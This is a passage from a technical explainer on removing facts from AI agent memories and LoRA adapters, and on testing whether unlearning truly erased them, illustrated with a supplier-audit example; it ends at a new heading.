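| Method | Recovered, smaller test (of 35) | Recovered, larger test (of 71) | Items erased, smaller test |
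|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| A separate key for each item | 22 | 67 | 35 |
| Linera, parents limited to the three closest items | 3 | 13 | 56 |
| Linera, everything in context as parents | 0 | 0 | 526 |

After ordinary deletion in the smaller test, all 35 secrets were still in unused pages of the SQLite file. An attacker who finds the text there does not need to reconstruct it from vectors.

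Using separate keys removed those remains but not the model's own copies. In the larger test, the exact secret was still readable in a derived memory in 60 of the 67 cases. The other seven leaked less specific information, such as the fact that the user had mentioned a door code.

The third row is a version that uses fewer resources by treating only the three items most similar to the new memory as its parents. In the larger test it leaked only topics. It failed when the model put something from a planted message into a summary that the similarity measure hadn't linked to that message.

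The comparison with separate keys is a little unfair, because that method destroyed only the keys to the forgotten messages. With a complete provenance graph, an operator could trace every derived memory and destroy its key too, which should protect the secrets equally well. Linera's advantage is that derived memories become unreadable even if the software never finds them. Linera still needs a complete record of the model's input when it wrote each memory, and a tool that reads memory without the software recording it would leave a gap in that record.

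### What the guarantee costs

Linera's rule, like Ohrimenko's dependence sets, also covers memories unrelated to the secret, so forgetting 35 messages in the smaller test made 526 items unreadable.

The loss follows a simple formula. Suppose an item has $f$ source messages behind it, including those behind any summaries that the model read, and users later forget a random share $p$ of all messages. The item survives only if every one of its sources does. Each source survives with probability $1-p$, so the item survives with probability

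$$(1-p)^f.$$

If $p$ = 1%, an item with four sources survives with probability $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$, so about 4% of such items are lost. With 130 sources, the probability falls to $0.99^{130} \approx 0.27$, and about 73% are lost.

The measured losses were close to the formula's predictions. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its memories from whole sessions and could also read earlier memories, items had an average of 181.5 sources. Applying the formula to each item separately predicted a loss of 77.2%, and the actual loss was 73.0%. Applying it to the average number of sources would give 84%, which is higher because many items had fewer sources than the average. When the same model wrote from four-turn windows and couldn't read earlier memories, items had an average of 3.8 sources, and the predicted and actual losses were both 3.8%.

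The effect of a single request matters more to someone who wants to remove one belief. In the smaller test, forgetting one turn erased an average of 58 derived memories, roughly 30% of the 193 or so that the model had written per conversation. With four-turn windows, it would erase at most three, because the model wrote no more than three facts from each window.

Ameur and colleagues also tried other window sizes with the 1.5B model on two conversations. The last column shows how well the words in the model's answers from its memories match those in the correct answers before any forgetting.

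| What the model read for each memory | Average sources | Lost when users forget 1% | Lost when users forget 10% | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 2.0 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 23.5 |
| 4 turns | 3.8 | 3.9% | 33.0% | 24.1 |
| 8 turns | 7.0 | 7.0% | 51.7% | 20.7 |
| 16 turns | 11.7 | 12.0% | 66.8% | 18.2 |
| A whole session and earlier memories | 126.2 | 64.4% | 100% | 12.9 |

Small windows gave better answers as well as smaller losses. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, scoring 31.8 with four-turn windows and 27.8 with whole sessions. Both are small models by late 2026 standards, and a stronger one might lose less detail when it summarises a session. But a model that sees only four turns at a time can't connect a late delivery in March with another in July, so it would never write "Norvik is often late" unless someone said so. These scores may not reflect that disadvantage.

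Linera works poorly with Mem0's default settings. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages each time it creates memories, so a forgotten message becomes a parent of many later memories. When Ameur and colleagues added Linera to Mem0 and forgot the two messages containing secrets, no secret remained in the files, but only one of the 11 memories survived. In the longer run, three of 130 survived.

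### Rebuilding what was lost

The operator can recover most of the lost material by having the model rewrite the affected memories from the remaining messages. Ameur and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, scoring only questions whose evidence had survived.

| | Before forgetting | 1% forgotten | After rebuilding | 10% forgotten | After rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 2.0 | 27.3 |
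| Four-turn windows | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

After users deleted 1% of the turns, the model had to reprocess 169 of the 272 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. With four-turn windows, it had to redo only 57 short passages. Encryption adds very little time. In a store of a million items where each memory depended only on source messages, a request took about nine milliseconds.

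Rebuilding requires the operator to keep the original messages. The new memories may also differ from the old ones by chance, as in Choudhary's rebuilds. Judging by the answer scores, the rebuilt memories seem about as useful overall, but they could still lack a particular conclusion that the company relied on.

### What key destruction can't reach

If Alice gave her door code in two messages and erases only one, the other message and everything derived from it stay readable. A rebuild could then put the code back into a summary. Separate records that imply a secret, like the contract and the dinner invitation in the Arden case, also remain.

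Linera can't erase copies that left the system before the request, such as an email the agent sent or an exported file. A running session may still hold the text in its working memory, where replay is the better remedy. The provenance graph isn't encrypted, so an attacker can see that a forgotten item existed, when the agent stored it and how many memories came from it.

The last gap is the model's own weights. A public fact may have been in the model's training data, so the agent could repeat it even with an empty memory. Private facts can get into weights too. If the company had trained an adapter on the agent's logs before Alice made her request, destroying the keys would not change the adapter.

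## Removing one fact from learned memory modules

If the company in the Norvik example trained an adapter on the agent's March logs, the agent may keep avoiding Norvik even after every note about the audit has been deleted.

Developers put memories into weights partly because a note in the prompt can get lost. In *No Time Like the Present* (2026), an agent using Qwen3.5-9B completed 51.4% of its tasks with no added memory. Adding a summary of its progress to the prompt lowered the completion rate to 49.3%, while training the same summary into an adapter raised it to 54.3%. In episodes of more than 30 steps, newer observations displaced the summary in the prompt, and the agent got stuck in the same ways as before.

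### How experience gets into weights

The usual kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer of a language model multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W_0$. LoRA leaves $W_0$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product adds a correction. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, write the layer's output as

$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, so together they contain 65,536.

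TMEM, which Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, describe, trains such an adapter while the agent works. When the conversation reaches a length limit, the agent writes question-and-answer pairs about it, such as "Which supplier failed its safety audit?" and "Norvik". TMEM trains the adapter on these pairs for a few steps, then clears the conversation and carries no text forward. In symbols,

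$$a_t \sim \pi_{\theta_0+\Delta_t}, \qquad \Delta_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(\Delta_t, a_t),$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the adapter, $a_t$ the pairs and $\mathcal{T}$ the training step. The model that writes the pairs already includes the adapter, so a false belief in the adapter can affect what the agent teaches itself next.

*PEAM* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Minecraft agent with three adapters, one each for crafting, gathering and combat. The agent trains them on successful attempts and on pairs that match a failed attempt with a corrected one. It used about 4,600 tokens per task, compared with 31,200 for an agent that looked up its past experience as text.

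Other models update a small set of "fast" weights as they read, while their pretrained weights stay fixed. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) calls this test-time memory and lists Titans, a 2025 design with a mechanism for controlling what the memory retains, as an example. *METTA* (2026) explains that fast weights of this kind reset with each new sequence, so ending the session discards them unless the software has saved a copy. Within a session, the way to remove a fact is the replay method from the section on text notes.

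MemoryLLM and M+ store experience as a pool of vectors instead. Yan, Mao and Guo (2026), in *MemDefrag*, describe the basic design. The model reads a passage, and the software saves the internal states that each layer produced. It adds this fragment, $m_n$, to the end of the pool $\theta$:

$$\theta_n = \mathrm{concat}(\theta_{n-1}, m_n).$$

The model then reads the pool before every question. When the pool is full, MemoryLLM and M+ make room by dropping random states from each layer separately.

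### Why the Norvik claim has no address

Researchers have found several places where a language model stores facts. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one line of work that treats a model's feed-forward layers as a lookup table. Each row of one matrix responds to certain patterns in the text, and the matching row of another makes certain words more likely. Other studies trace facts to individual neurons, attention heads, or circuits that run through many layers. One hypothesis is that the model keeps several unrelated facts under the same key.

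*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) identified which weights image classifiers used for the images to keep and which they used for the images to forget. The method couldn't simply clear the weights that made up 59% to 95% of the capacity in use, apparently because both groups of images relied on them.

Even a complete training log doesn't solve this, because each training step starts from the weights that the earlier steps produced. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards a target. The Norvik note has a target of 8 and moves the weight to 4. The next example has a target of 4, so the weight stays there. The log records that the Norvik note added 4, and subtracting that gives 0. But a model trained only on the second example would have ended at 2.

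Memory pools come closer to giving each fragment an address. In the basic design, the model computes each fragment without reading the earlier ones, so deleting the Norvik fragment leaves no trace of it in the others. The software has to know where the fragment begins and ends, which random dropping makes harder to track.

The model's attention can help find a fragment. Yan and colleagues stored 20 passages in Llama-3.1-8B and asked about one of them. At layer 13, the right passage received the most attention 85.6% of the time, so deleting the top-ranked fragment would remove the wrong one about one time in seven. Finding the order ban would probably be harder, since a question about the audit isn't about the ban.

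Waiting for random dropping to remove the claim isn't reliable either. If each update dropped 5% of the states, about 8% of the fragment would remain after 50 updates. In Yan and colleagues' test, MemoryLLM and M+ still answered about 17% of questions correctly after 50 updates.

### Dropping the whole module

The simplest remedy is to remove the adapter. The layer then computes $h = W_0x$, as it did before training. This takes almost no time and needs no list of forbidden answers. If the company has merged $BA$ into the main weights, it can reload the original model.

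The company has to know which adapters were trained on the mistaken note or anything based on it. Removal is exact for everything learned through those adapters, but it can't remove a fact the base model already knew. For a privacy request, the company also has to delete the adapter files and their backups.

In the Norvik case, dropping the March adapter removes the audit claim and the order ban, along with the agent's ordering habits and everything else it learned that month. Smaller adapters would reduce the loss. *Parametric Skills* (2026) gives each skill its own adapter, which a developer can add, remove or swap. PEAM's three adapters are much broader, so removing one bad lesson about fighting would also remove every other combat skill in the same adapter. PEAM can fall back on a slower language model when an adapter is missing. However, its store of past attempts remains, and later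 training could teach the same lesson again.

### Going back to a checkpoint

Retraining without the source keeps more of what the module learned. If training ran through batches 1 to $T$ and the false claim first appeared in batch $t$, the company loads the weights saved after batch $t-1$ and reruns the remaining batches with the claim removed. This takes at most $T - t + 1$ batches, the same limit as for steps when replaying a session. If the March adapter trained on one batch per day and the claim appeared on 3 March, the company reruns 29 of the 31 batches.

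Retraining produces the model that would have existed without the claim, apart from the usual randomness of training, but only if the company removes every example that carries the claim. These include the ban, the remark in the monthly summary and the chat message that repeats the claim. With a system like TMEM, the company also has to regenerate the question-and-answer pairs written after the claim arrived, because the model that wrote them may already have learned it.

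The optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, also stores information about earlier updates, called its state. *Form and Function* (2026) shows that correcting the weights but not this state preserves traces of the deleted data. Resetting the state reduces the contamination but doesn't recreate the state the optimizer would have had without that data. The company should therefore restore the optimizer's state from the same checkpoint as the weights.

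SISA, a 2021 method, reduces the computation needed for exact retraining by splitting the data into separate shards and saving checkpoints during training. A deletion then requires retraining only the models trained on the affected shards. According to *DP2Unlearning* (2025), SISA is impractical for LLMs because storing, retraining and running so many models takes too many resources. The paper also describes APA, which trains one adapter per shard. APA takes less computation to retrain but generalises poorly and uses a lot of memory.

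Sharding helps less when several examples carry the same belief. If $n$ examples fall at random into $S$ equal shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^n\right).$$

The Norvik error takes up four entries. With four weekly shards, the company would have to retrain 2.7 of them on average, or 68% of the data. With 20 shards, it would have to retrain 3.7 on average, or 19% of the data, but each adapter would learn from much less data.

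The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large LLMs. That is fair for retraining a whole model, but retraining an adapter on one small company's monthly logs takes far less computation. If the company still has the logs, correcting them and retraining the adapter is probably its best option, though someone who wants a diagnosis erased may object to the company keeping the logs at all.

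### Training the model to stop giving the answer

Gradient unlearning further trains the current weights to make the unwanted answer less likely. The crudest version, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training update and keeps lowering the answer's probability for as long as it runs, which can ruin the model's other abilities.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), introduced in 2024, eases off as the answer becomes less likely. For each question $x$ and unwanted answer $y$ in the forget set $F$, it minimises

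$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the unlearning, $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the pressure falls. Compared with gradient ascent, each step has a weight of

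$$\frac{2\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta}.$$

The weight is 1 at the start, when both models give the answer the same probability. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was then.

*LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains on denials and wrong answers. One example pairs the question "What is the capital of France?" with "The capital of France is not Paris." LUNE freezes the model and trains only a LoRA adapter, which typically has 0.1% to 1% as many parameters as the model.

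Teaching the agent that "Norvik did not fail its safety audit" corrects the Norvik mistake because the denial is true. Using the same method to remove the fact that a patient has diabetes would teach the agent, falsely, that the patient does not have it.

Before starting, the company has to write down what the agent should forget, and most methods also need examples of what it should keep. The list of what to forget has to cover more than the audit itself, because training the agent to answer "Which supplier failed?" differently may not change its answer to "Where should we buy gloves?" The benchmark in *MAAT* (2026) tests unlearning on 1,000 questions of each of five types (who, what, when, where and why), because earlier tests had neglected causal knowledge. In the company's case, a causal question would be "Why don't we order from Norvik?"

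None of this is exact. According to *BLADE* (2026), unlearning harms other abilities because the knowledge to keep and the knowledge to forget share internal representations. A model can also retain an answer it no longer gives. Xu and colleagues note that a model that always picks its most likely next word is certain to pick any word with a probability above 50%. If unlearning lowers the probability of "Norvik" from 90% to 40% and another name has 45%, the model will never output "Norvik" when it picks words this way, though it still strongly associates the name with the failed audit.

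If the company unlearns a belief by adding a second adapter to counteract the first, the belief remains in the first. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) keeps its changes in such an add-on, and removing the add-on restores the model's original computation. This makes mistakes easy to undo, but for a privacy request it suppresses the belief without deleting it.

### How the methods did on a trained skill

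Zhao and colleagues tested these methods as part of MemoRepair, the system that withdraws and rebuilds memories after a deletion. The trained skill was a LoRA adapter for ToolLLaMA-7B, a 2023 model trained to call software tools. MemoRepair used its provenance graph to sort the training examples into those to forget and those to keep, and each method received the same two sets.

The table gives results for six of the eight methods. RMU pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when the model processes text it should forget. BLUR treats forgetting some knowledge and keeping the rest as two nested training problems.

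| Method | Suppression of the forget set (%) | Usefulness retained (%) | Repairs that passed the checks (%) | Computing time (LUNE = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 91.8 | 96.2 | 92.5 | 8.4 |
| BLUR | 88.2 | 91.9 | 82.1 | 3.7 |
| LUNE | 86.4 | 93.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| NPO | 81.7 | 88.9 | 72.4 | 1.3 |
| SimNPO, a simpler NPO | 80.4 | 90.7 | 75.8 | 1.2 |
| RMU | 78.9 | 91.1 | 71.6 | 1.5 |

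Retraining was best on every measure except cost. The retrained skill never learned from the deleted examples, yet it scored only 91.8% on suppression. A score of 100% would therefore be the wrong goal, because it would mean suppressing things a skill can do without the deleted data.

LUNE offered the best balance in this test, but about 15% of its repairs failed the checks. Zhao and colleagues warn that none of the results should count as exact erasure. The test also covers only one skill on an old model.

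### Rewriting one association

Model editing changes a single stored association directly. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), dates from 2022. It treats a feed-forward matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key $k_*$ is the model's internal representation of the subject, here Norvik, and the value carries what the model is about to recall. To replace the current value $Wk_*$ with a new one, $v_*$, ROME computes

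$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that the layer usually receives, so the edit disturbs common keys less. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $W'k_* = v_*$, as required.

The side effects come from other keys that resemble $k_*$. Leaving out $C$ and giving every key a length of 1, the output for another key $k$ changes by

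$$(k_* \cdot k)\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

If the key for a question about Norvik's delivery times has a similarity of 0.6 to $k_*$, it receives 60% of the change.

An edit takes far less compute than retraining, but the developer needs to know which layer to change, which association to target and what to replace it with. The need for a replacement makes ROME better suited to correction than to deletion. The edited model also differs from one trained without the claim, because the edit leaves everything else the claim influenced unchanged.

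For the March adapter, the company could edit the combined weights, $W_0 + BA$, so that the model recalls that Norvik passed its audit. Halvorsen would need a separate edit, and the agent might still avoid ordering from Norvik. Tests with the 2023 benchmark RippleEdits showed that edited models often fail to update facts that follow from the edited one.

Repeated edits can do much more damage. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that corrected a series of false statements in GPT2-XL. After all the edits, the model edited with ROME had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 103.8 on text that the edits should not have affected, compared with 1.01 and 1.04 for two methods that use separate adapters. GPT2-XL is from 2019, and a long series of edits is more relevant to an agent that receives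 regular deletion requests than to a company that wants to fix a single mistake.

### When weights and notes refill each other

An agent with both notes and a trained adapter needs repairs in both. Zhao and colleagues also tested each repair alone. The second column shows how often the agent's later actions relied on outdated information.

| Repair | Actions using outdated information (%) | Suppression in the weights (%) |
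|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8.7 |
| Weights only, with LUNE | 83.4 | 85.7 |
| Stored memories only | 0 | 12.5 |
| Both | 0 | 86.4 |

A belief can also return if the company removes it from only the notes or only the adapter. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this backflow. If the company deletes only the notes, the agent may still tell someone that Norvik failed its audit and then save that conversation as a new memory. The next round of training can also put the claim back into a cleaned adapter if the notes remain.

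Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU) cleans the stored memory first. It adds the deleted records to a blocklist so that searches skip them immediately, then follows a provenance graph to the memories derived from them. It removes those with no other source and keeps the rest. The March summary also draws on delivery records, so it could survive with its remark about trouble with Norvik.

SBU then trains the weights to minimise

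$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}}^{D_R} + \lambda_F T^2 L_{\mathrm{KL}}^{D_F}.$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the data to keep, $D_R$. The second measures how far the model's answers about the data to forget, $D_F$, are from those of a model with random weights. $\lambda_F$ sets the weight of the second term, and the temperature $T$ smooths the probabilities. This loss is meant to make the model uncertain about $D_F$, whereas gradient ascent tends to make it confidently wrong.

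Wang and colleagues tested SBU on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. The table shows the results when they tried to make the model forget 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last column shows how well a program could guess from the model's errors which questions the model was trained on, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What they cleaned | Correct on questions to forget (%) | Correct on unseen questions (%) | Guessing what it trained on |
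|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3 | 91.0 | 0.637 |
| Stored memory only | 85.7 | 88.3 | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3 | 91.0 | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0 | 92.5 | 0.552 |

Cleaning the weights caused most of the forgetting. Cleaning the memory as well lowered accuracy by only another 1.3 points, but made the training data harder to identify.

The drop to 73% is too large if the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen these 100 questions. Such a model should score around 90% on them, as on other unseen questions, so SBU has apparently taught the model to do badly on these in particular. Exam questions are also a poor substitute for private facts in this test, because a model with good medical knowledge can answer them without having seen them.

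The evidence that both the memory and the weights need cleaning is also mixed. On MedMCQA, another set of exam questions, deleting the memories left accuracy on the forgotten questions at 88.3%. But rebuilding the memory from only the records to be kept, without changing the weights, lowered it to 72.0%, almost the same as SBU's 71.3%.

NPO removed too little in one test and too much in another. On the 100 MedQA questions, the model scored 90.0% after NPO, no lower than the original model. When NPO was used to remove 1,000 questions from a third set, MedReason, the model's accuracy on general medical questions fell to 62.3%, compared with 89.8% for SBU.

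Wang and colleagues also ran a short test in which the agent stored facts, answered questions, deleted some of the facts and answered again. Retrieval of the deleted facts fell from 100% to zero. A case study found backflow after cleaning only one side, but the main results don't measure how often it happens over weeks of use. For the Norvik mistake, it still makes sense for the company to correct the notes and logs before it retrains the adapter on them.

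### Can any learned memory revert a single update?

In June 2026, Ding and colleagues wrote that none of the works on learned memory in their survey offered a way to trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and to revert that update without repeating all the training. Those works included TMEM and PEAM.

The claim holds for those two systems. TMEM trains one adapter on everything, and PEAM can trace a behaviour only to one of three categories. But SoLA, which Luo and colleagues published in March 2026, comes close to meeting the survey's requirement. They designed it to correct models, which may be why the survey's section on agent memory doesn't include it.

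SoLA trains a separate adapter for each edit, then freezes it. It stores each adapter with a key taken from the model's internal state at the last word of the input. For each new question, SoLA finds the closest key and uses its adapter only if the distance is below 0.01. The software can therefore log which adapter contributed to an answer. Removing a key revokes its edit without changing any other adapter, and the model goes back to its original behaviour on that question.

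If the company had trained one adapter per note, it could delete the one for the Norvik audit without losing the other March notes. Removing the key only suppresses the claim, so for a privacy request the company would also have to delete the adapter. The ban and the near-duplicate would have their own adapters, which the company would have to find separately. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that such designs can also send a question to the wrong module. Luo and colleagues tested SoLA on BERT, T5 and GPT2-XL, which are all old and small, so SoLA may not work as well on a current model.

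In November 2026, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, gave facts approximate addresses inside a single adapter. The adapter has a rank of 32, so its matrix $B$ has 32 columns, and each fact goes into two of them. This gives

$$\binom{32}{2} = 496$$

possible addresses. Each column also has its own rate of decay. If $\Delta t$ days pass between two events, column $i$ shrinks by a factor of

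$$e^{-\Delta t/\tau_i}.$$

With the shortest lifespan they used, $\tau = 25$, about 2% of a column's strength is left after 100 days.

A developer who knew the Norvik claim's address could set its two columns to zero at once. But this would damage any other fact stored at that address, or at any of the 60 addresses (out of the other 495) that share one of its columns. A new fact also overwrites the decay rate of an older one that uses the same column.

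Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested the design on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The model correctly answered "Unknown" to 59% of questions about expired facts, while models trained with three ordinary adapter methods never did. It was right about current facts 68% of the time, compared with 82% for the best of those three. A second adapter turns weak memories into "Unknown", so that answer doesn't prove the fact is completely gone from the columns.

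Sparse memory layers are another way to narrow the search. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) stores new facts by updating only the few memory slots most relevant to them, which causes less forgetting of old facts than LoRA does. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added such layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters. Both papers aim to help models learn. To delete a fact, a developer would have to log which slots each fact changed, and later facts might have changed the same slots.

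Subtraction works if each write is independent of what the memory already holds. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a small experimental model that combines each fact's key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ into one vector, then adds all these vectors together:

$$m = \sum_i k_i \circledast v_i.$$

To forget fact $j$, the software recomputes $k_j \circledast v_j$ from the original text and subtracts it from $m$. In a test with five facts, recall of the deleted fact fell from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing. Recall of the other four was 84.1%. The method requires keeping the fact's original text until the deletion.

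*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) tests deletion in Gemma 3, an ordinary language model. The software records which rows of the model's computed memory belong to each exchange with the user, and leaves those rows out after a deletion request. Later rows may still partly reflect the deleted exchange, so the test compares the result with a rerun that omits the exchange.

A developer can also keep individual facts out of the weights. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) tested a model trained to look facts up in an external database. After 12,228 deletions from the database, the weights supplied the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases, and the other leaks came from information the model could still retrieve. The company could train its adapter to compare suppliers and write emails, and leave the audit results in notes. It would have to remove those results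 from the logs before training. Han and colleagues also recommend recording where each update came from and testing whether it changed anything else.

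## Testing whether model weights have forgotten a fact

Suppose the company unlearns the Norvik claim from its March adapter instead of retraining the adapter, and the model stops mentioning the audit. An adapter has no text to search, so the company needs another way to tell whether the claim is gone or the model has only stopped stating it. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats these as different outcomes that need different evidence, partly because apparently forgotten knowledge often comes back after a little more training.

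### Forgotten text that came back

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, forget research abstracts and computer code. They ran 100 forget requests in a row, measured the model's accuracy, then briefly fine-tuned it on the forgotten data and measured again. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the text to forget and 65.5% on the text to keep.

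| Method | Text to forget: after unlearning → after fine-tuning (%) | Text to keep: after unlearning → after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Training on random labels | 0.1 → 80.8 | 0.4 → 65.3 |
| NPO | 51.0 → 82.7 | 52.3 → 65.5 |
| Gradient ascent, six times the learning rate | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |

At the lower learning rate, accuracy recovered fully with all three methods. It also recovered on the text the model was meant to keep, even though the fine-tuning data didn't include that text, so unlearning had mostly suppressed the model's knowledge of it. Recovery on the forgotten text is weaker evidence of suppression, because fine-tuning on a text can also teach it to a model that has never seen it. But fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten data was enough to restore performance, which makes reteaching a less likely explanation.

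The higher learning rate made the loss permanent by destroying the model. Where the damage was reversible, fine-tuning restored text that jailbreaks, lower numerical precision and prompts containing five forgotten examples did not. A tester who tried only those three methods would have wrongly concluded that the text was gone.

### Direct questions and questions about consequences

The company would start by asking the model, in many different wordings, which supplier failed its audit. The layout of the questions also matters, because a tester who used only the chat window could miss facts that the model would give in another layout. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 on reworded questions about newly trained facts when the questions used the plain question-and-answer layout of its training, but 0.30 when they went through the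 chat template.

Emphasising key words in a question can also recover "unlearned" knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from some of these words. Emphasising them in the prompt recovered about twice as much knowledge as sampling the model's answers at random.

A leading question can cause a false alarm, though. If the company asks "Did Norvik fail its audit?" and the model answers yes, it may be guessing. The survey by Xu and colleagues recommends trying the same attack on things the model never learned. If the model also answers yes about a supplier with no audit record, its answer about Norvik is weak evidence that the claim is still in its weights.

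Questions about consequences, such as where to buy gloves, can reveal a belief that the model no longer states. But a model can also store a fact without being able to use it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They asked, for example, whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

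Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted a statement of the fact. When training had only repeated the fact, accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict grading than under lenient grading. Training on 24 varied examples narrowed the gap to 3 or 4 points. The company therefore needs both questions that ask for the fact and questions that require a conclusion from it.

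A model that fails every question about a fact may still retain some trace of it. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on twenty facts in sequence and found 54 cases, all from training on repeated statements, in which it could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact. They measured the log-probability the model gave to a sentence stating that fact. In the median case, 69% of the increase from the original training remained. The model forgot these facts as a side effect of training on later ones. Deliberate unlearning could push the probability much lower, even below that of a model that never learned the fact.

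### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to guess whether a particular text was in the training data. A common version, min-k%, scores a text by its least likely words:

$$\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i \in I_k} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Here $I_k$ contains the k% of words (strictly, tokens) to which the model gives the lowest probability. A text the model hasn't been trained on usually contains a few words with low probability, and training on the text raises even those probabilities. The tester compares the scores of forgotten texts with those of other texts. The usual summary is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen text from the other. An AUC of 50% means that the scores don't distinguish the two groups.

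This test can expose a trace even when the model refuses to answer, but it checks for particular texts, so it could miss a belief the model learned from a paraphrase. It can also give a false alarm. In the last row of the table above, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the forgotten text to only 2.1%, but the AUC rose from 26.1% to 74.5%, higher than before unlearning. Xu and colleagues explain that the probabilities of the forgotten texts can recover faster than those of the retained texts, which makes the two groups easy to tell apart even if the model has recovered little knowledge.

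### Brief retraining with a control

Retraining a model can reveal knowledge that questions don't bring out, but the tester has to determine whether the model recovered the fact or learned it anew. The best control is a model that never learned the fact and gets the same retraining.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) makes this comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B with invented facts. One version of the model was trained on each fact, and another on the same names and answers without the connection between them. Both were then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which partly erased the original ones. After that, the first version needed about 0.7 fewer updates than the second to learn an original fact. A completely new fact needed about four updates, so the earlier learning saved roughly 18% of them.

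The saving is an average over 192 facts, so a test of one claim might not detect it. Forgetting was also incomplete, and the first version still did better before relearning began. Its advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this, but Zhou doesn't claim to have removed every difference.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on harmless examples brought forgotten answers back when the examples had the same sentence form as the forgotten material, even if they were about other people or things. Examples about the same subjects in a different form did not. The company could therefore retrain a copy of the model on questions like "Which supplier changed its address?", with answers about other firms. If the model then named Norvik as the supplier that failed its audit, it couldn't have learned that from the retraining.

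If an agent keeps learning, later training may bring back a fact that its weights seemed to have forgotten. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), training a model only on new facts made its recall of old facts collapse and then return. The company should therefore repeat its questions after later rounds of training.

### Lower numerical precision

Developers often round a model's weights to 4 bits before deployment to save memory, and this alone can undo unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that gradient unlearning changes each weight in Llama-3.1-8B by about $10^{-6}$, while the rounding steps are about $8.4 \times 10^{-4}$ wide, or 840 times as large. Most weights therefore round to the same value as before unlearning. The paper cites a 2025 study in which rounding recovered up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge.

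Rounding the model's weights is an easy test to run because it needs no training and none of the data the model was meant to forget, but it exposes only changes small enough for rounding to erase. A larger change can survive rounding even if it only suppresses the fact without removing it.

Good forgetting at full precision doesn't predict good forgetting after the weights are rounded to fewer bits. *DurableUn* (2026) compared seven methods, including gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the data to keep. Gradient difference forgot best at full precision but was the most fragile at 4 bits. That test rounded the adapter, and models with the adapter merged into the main weights behaved differently, so the company should test the exact version it plans to deploy.

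### Reading internal states

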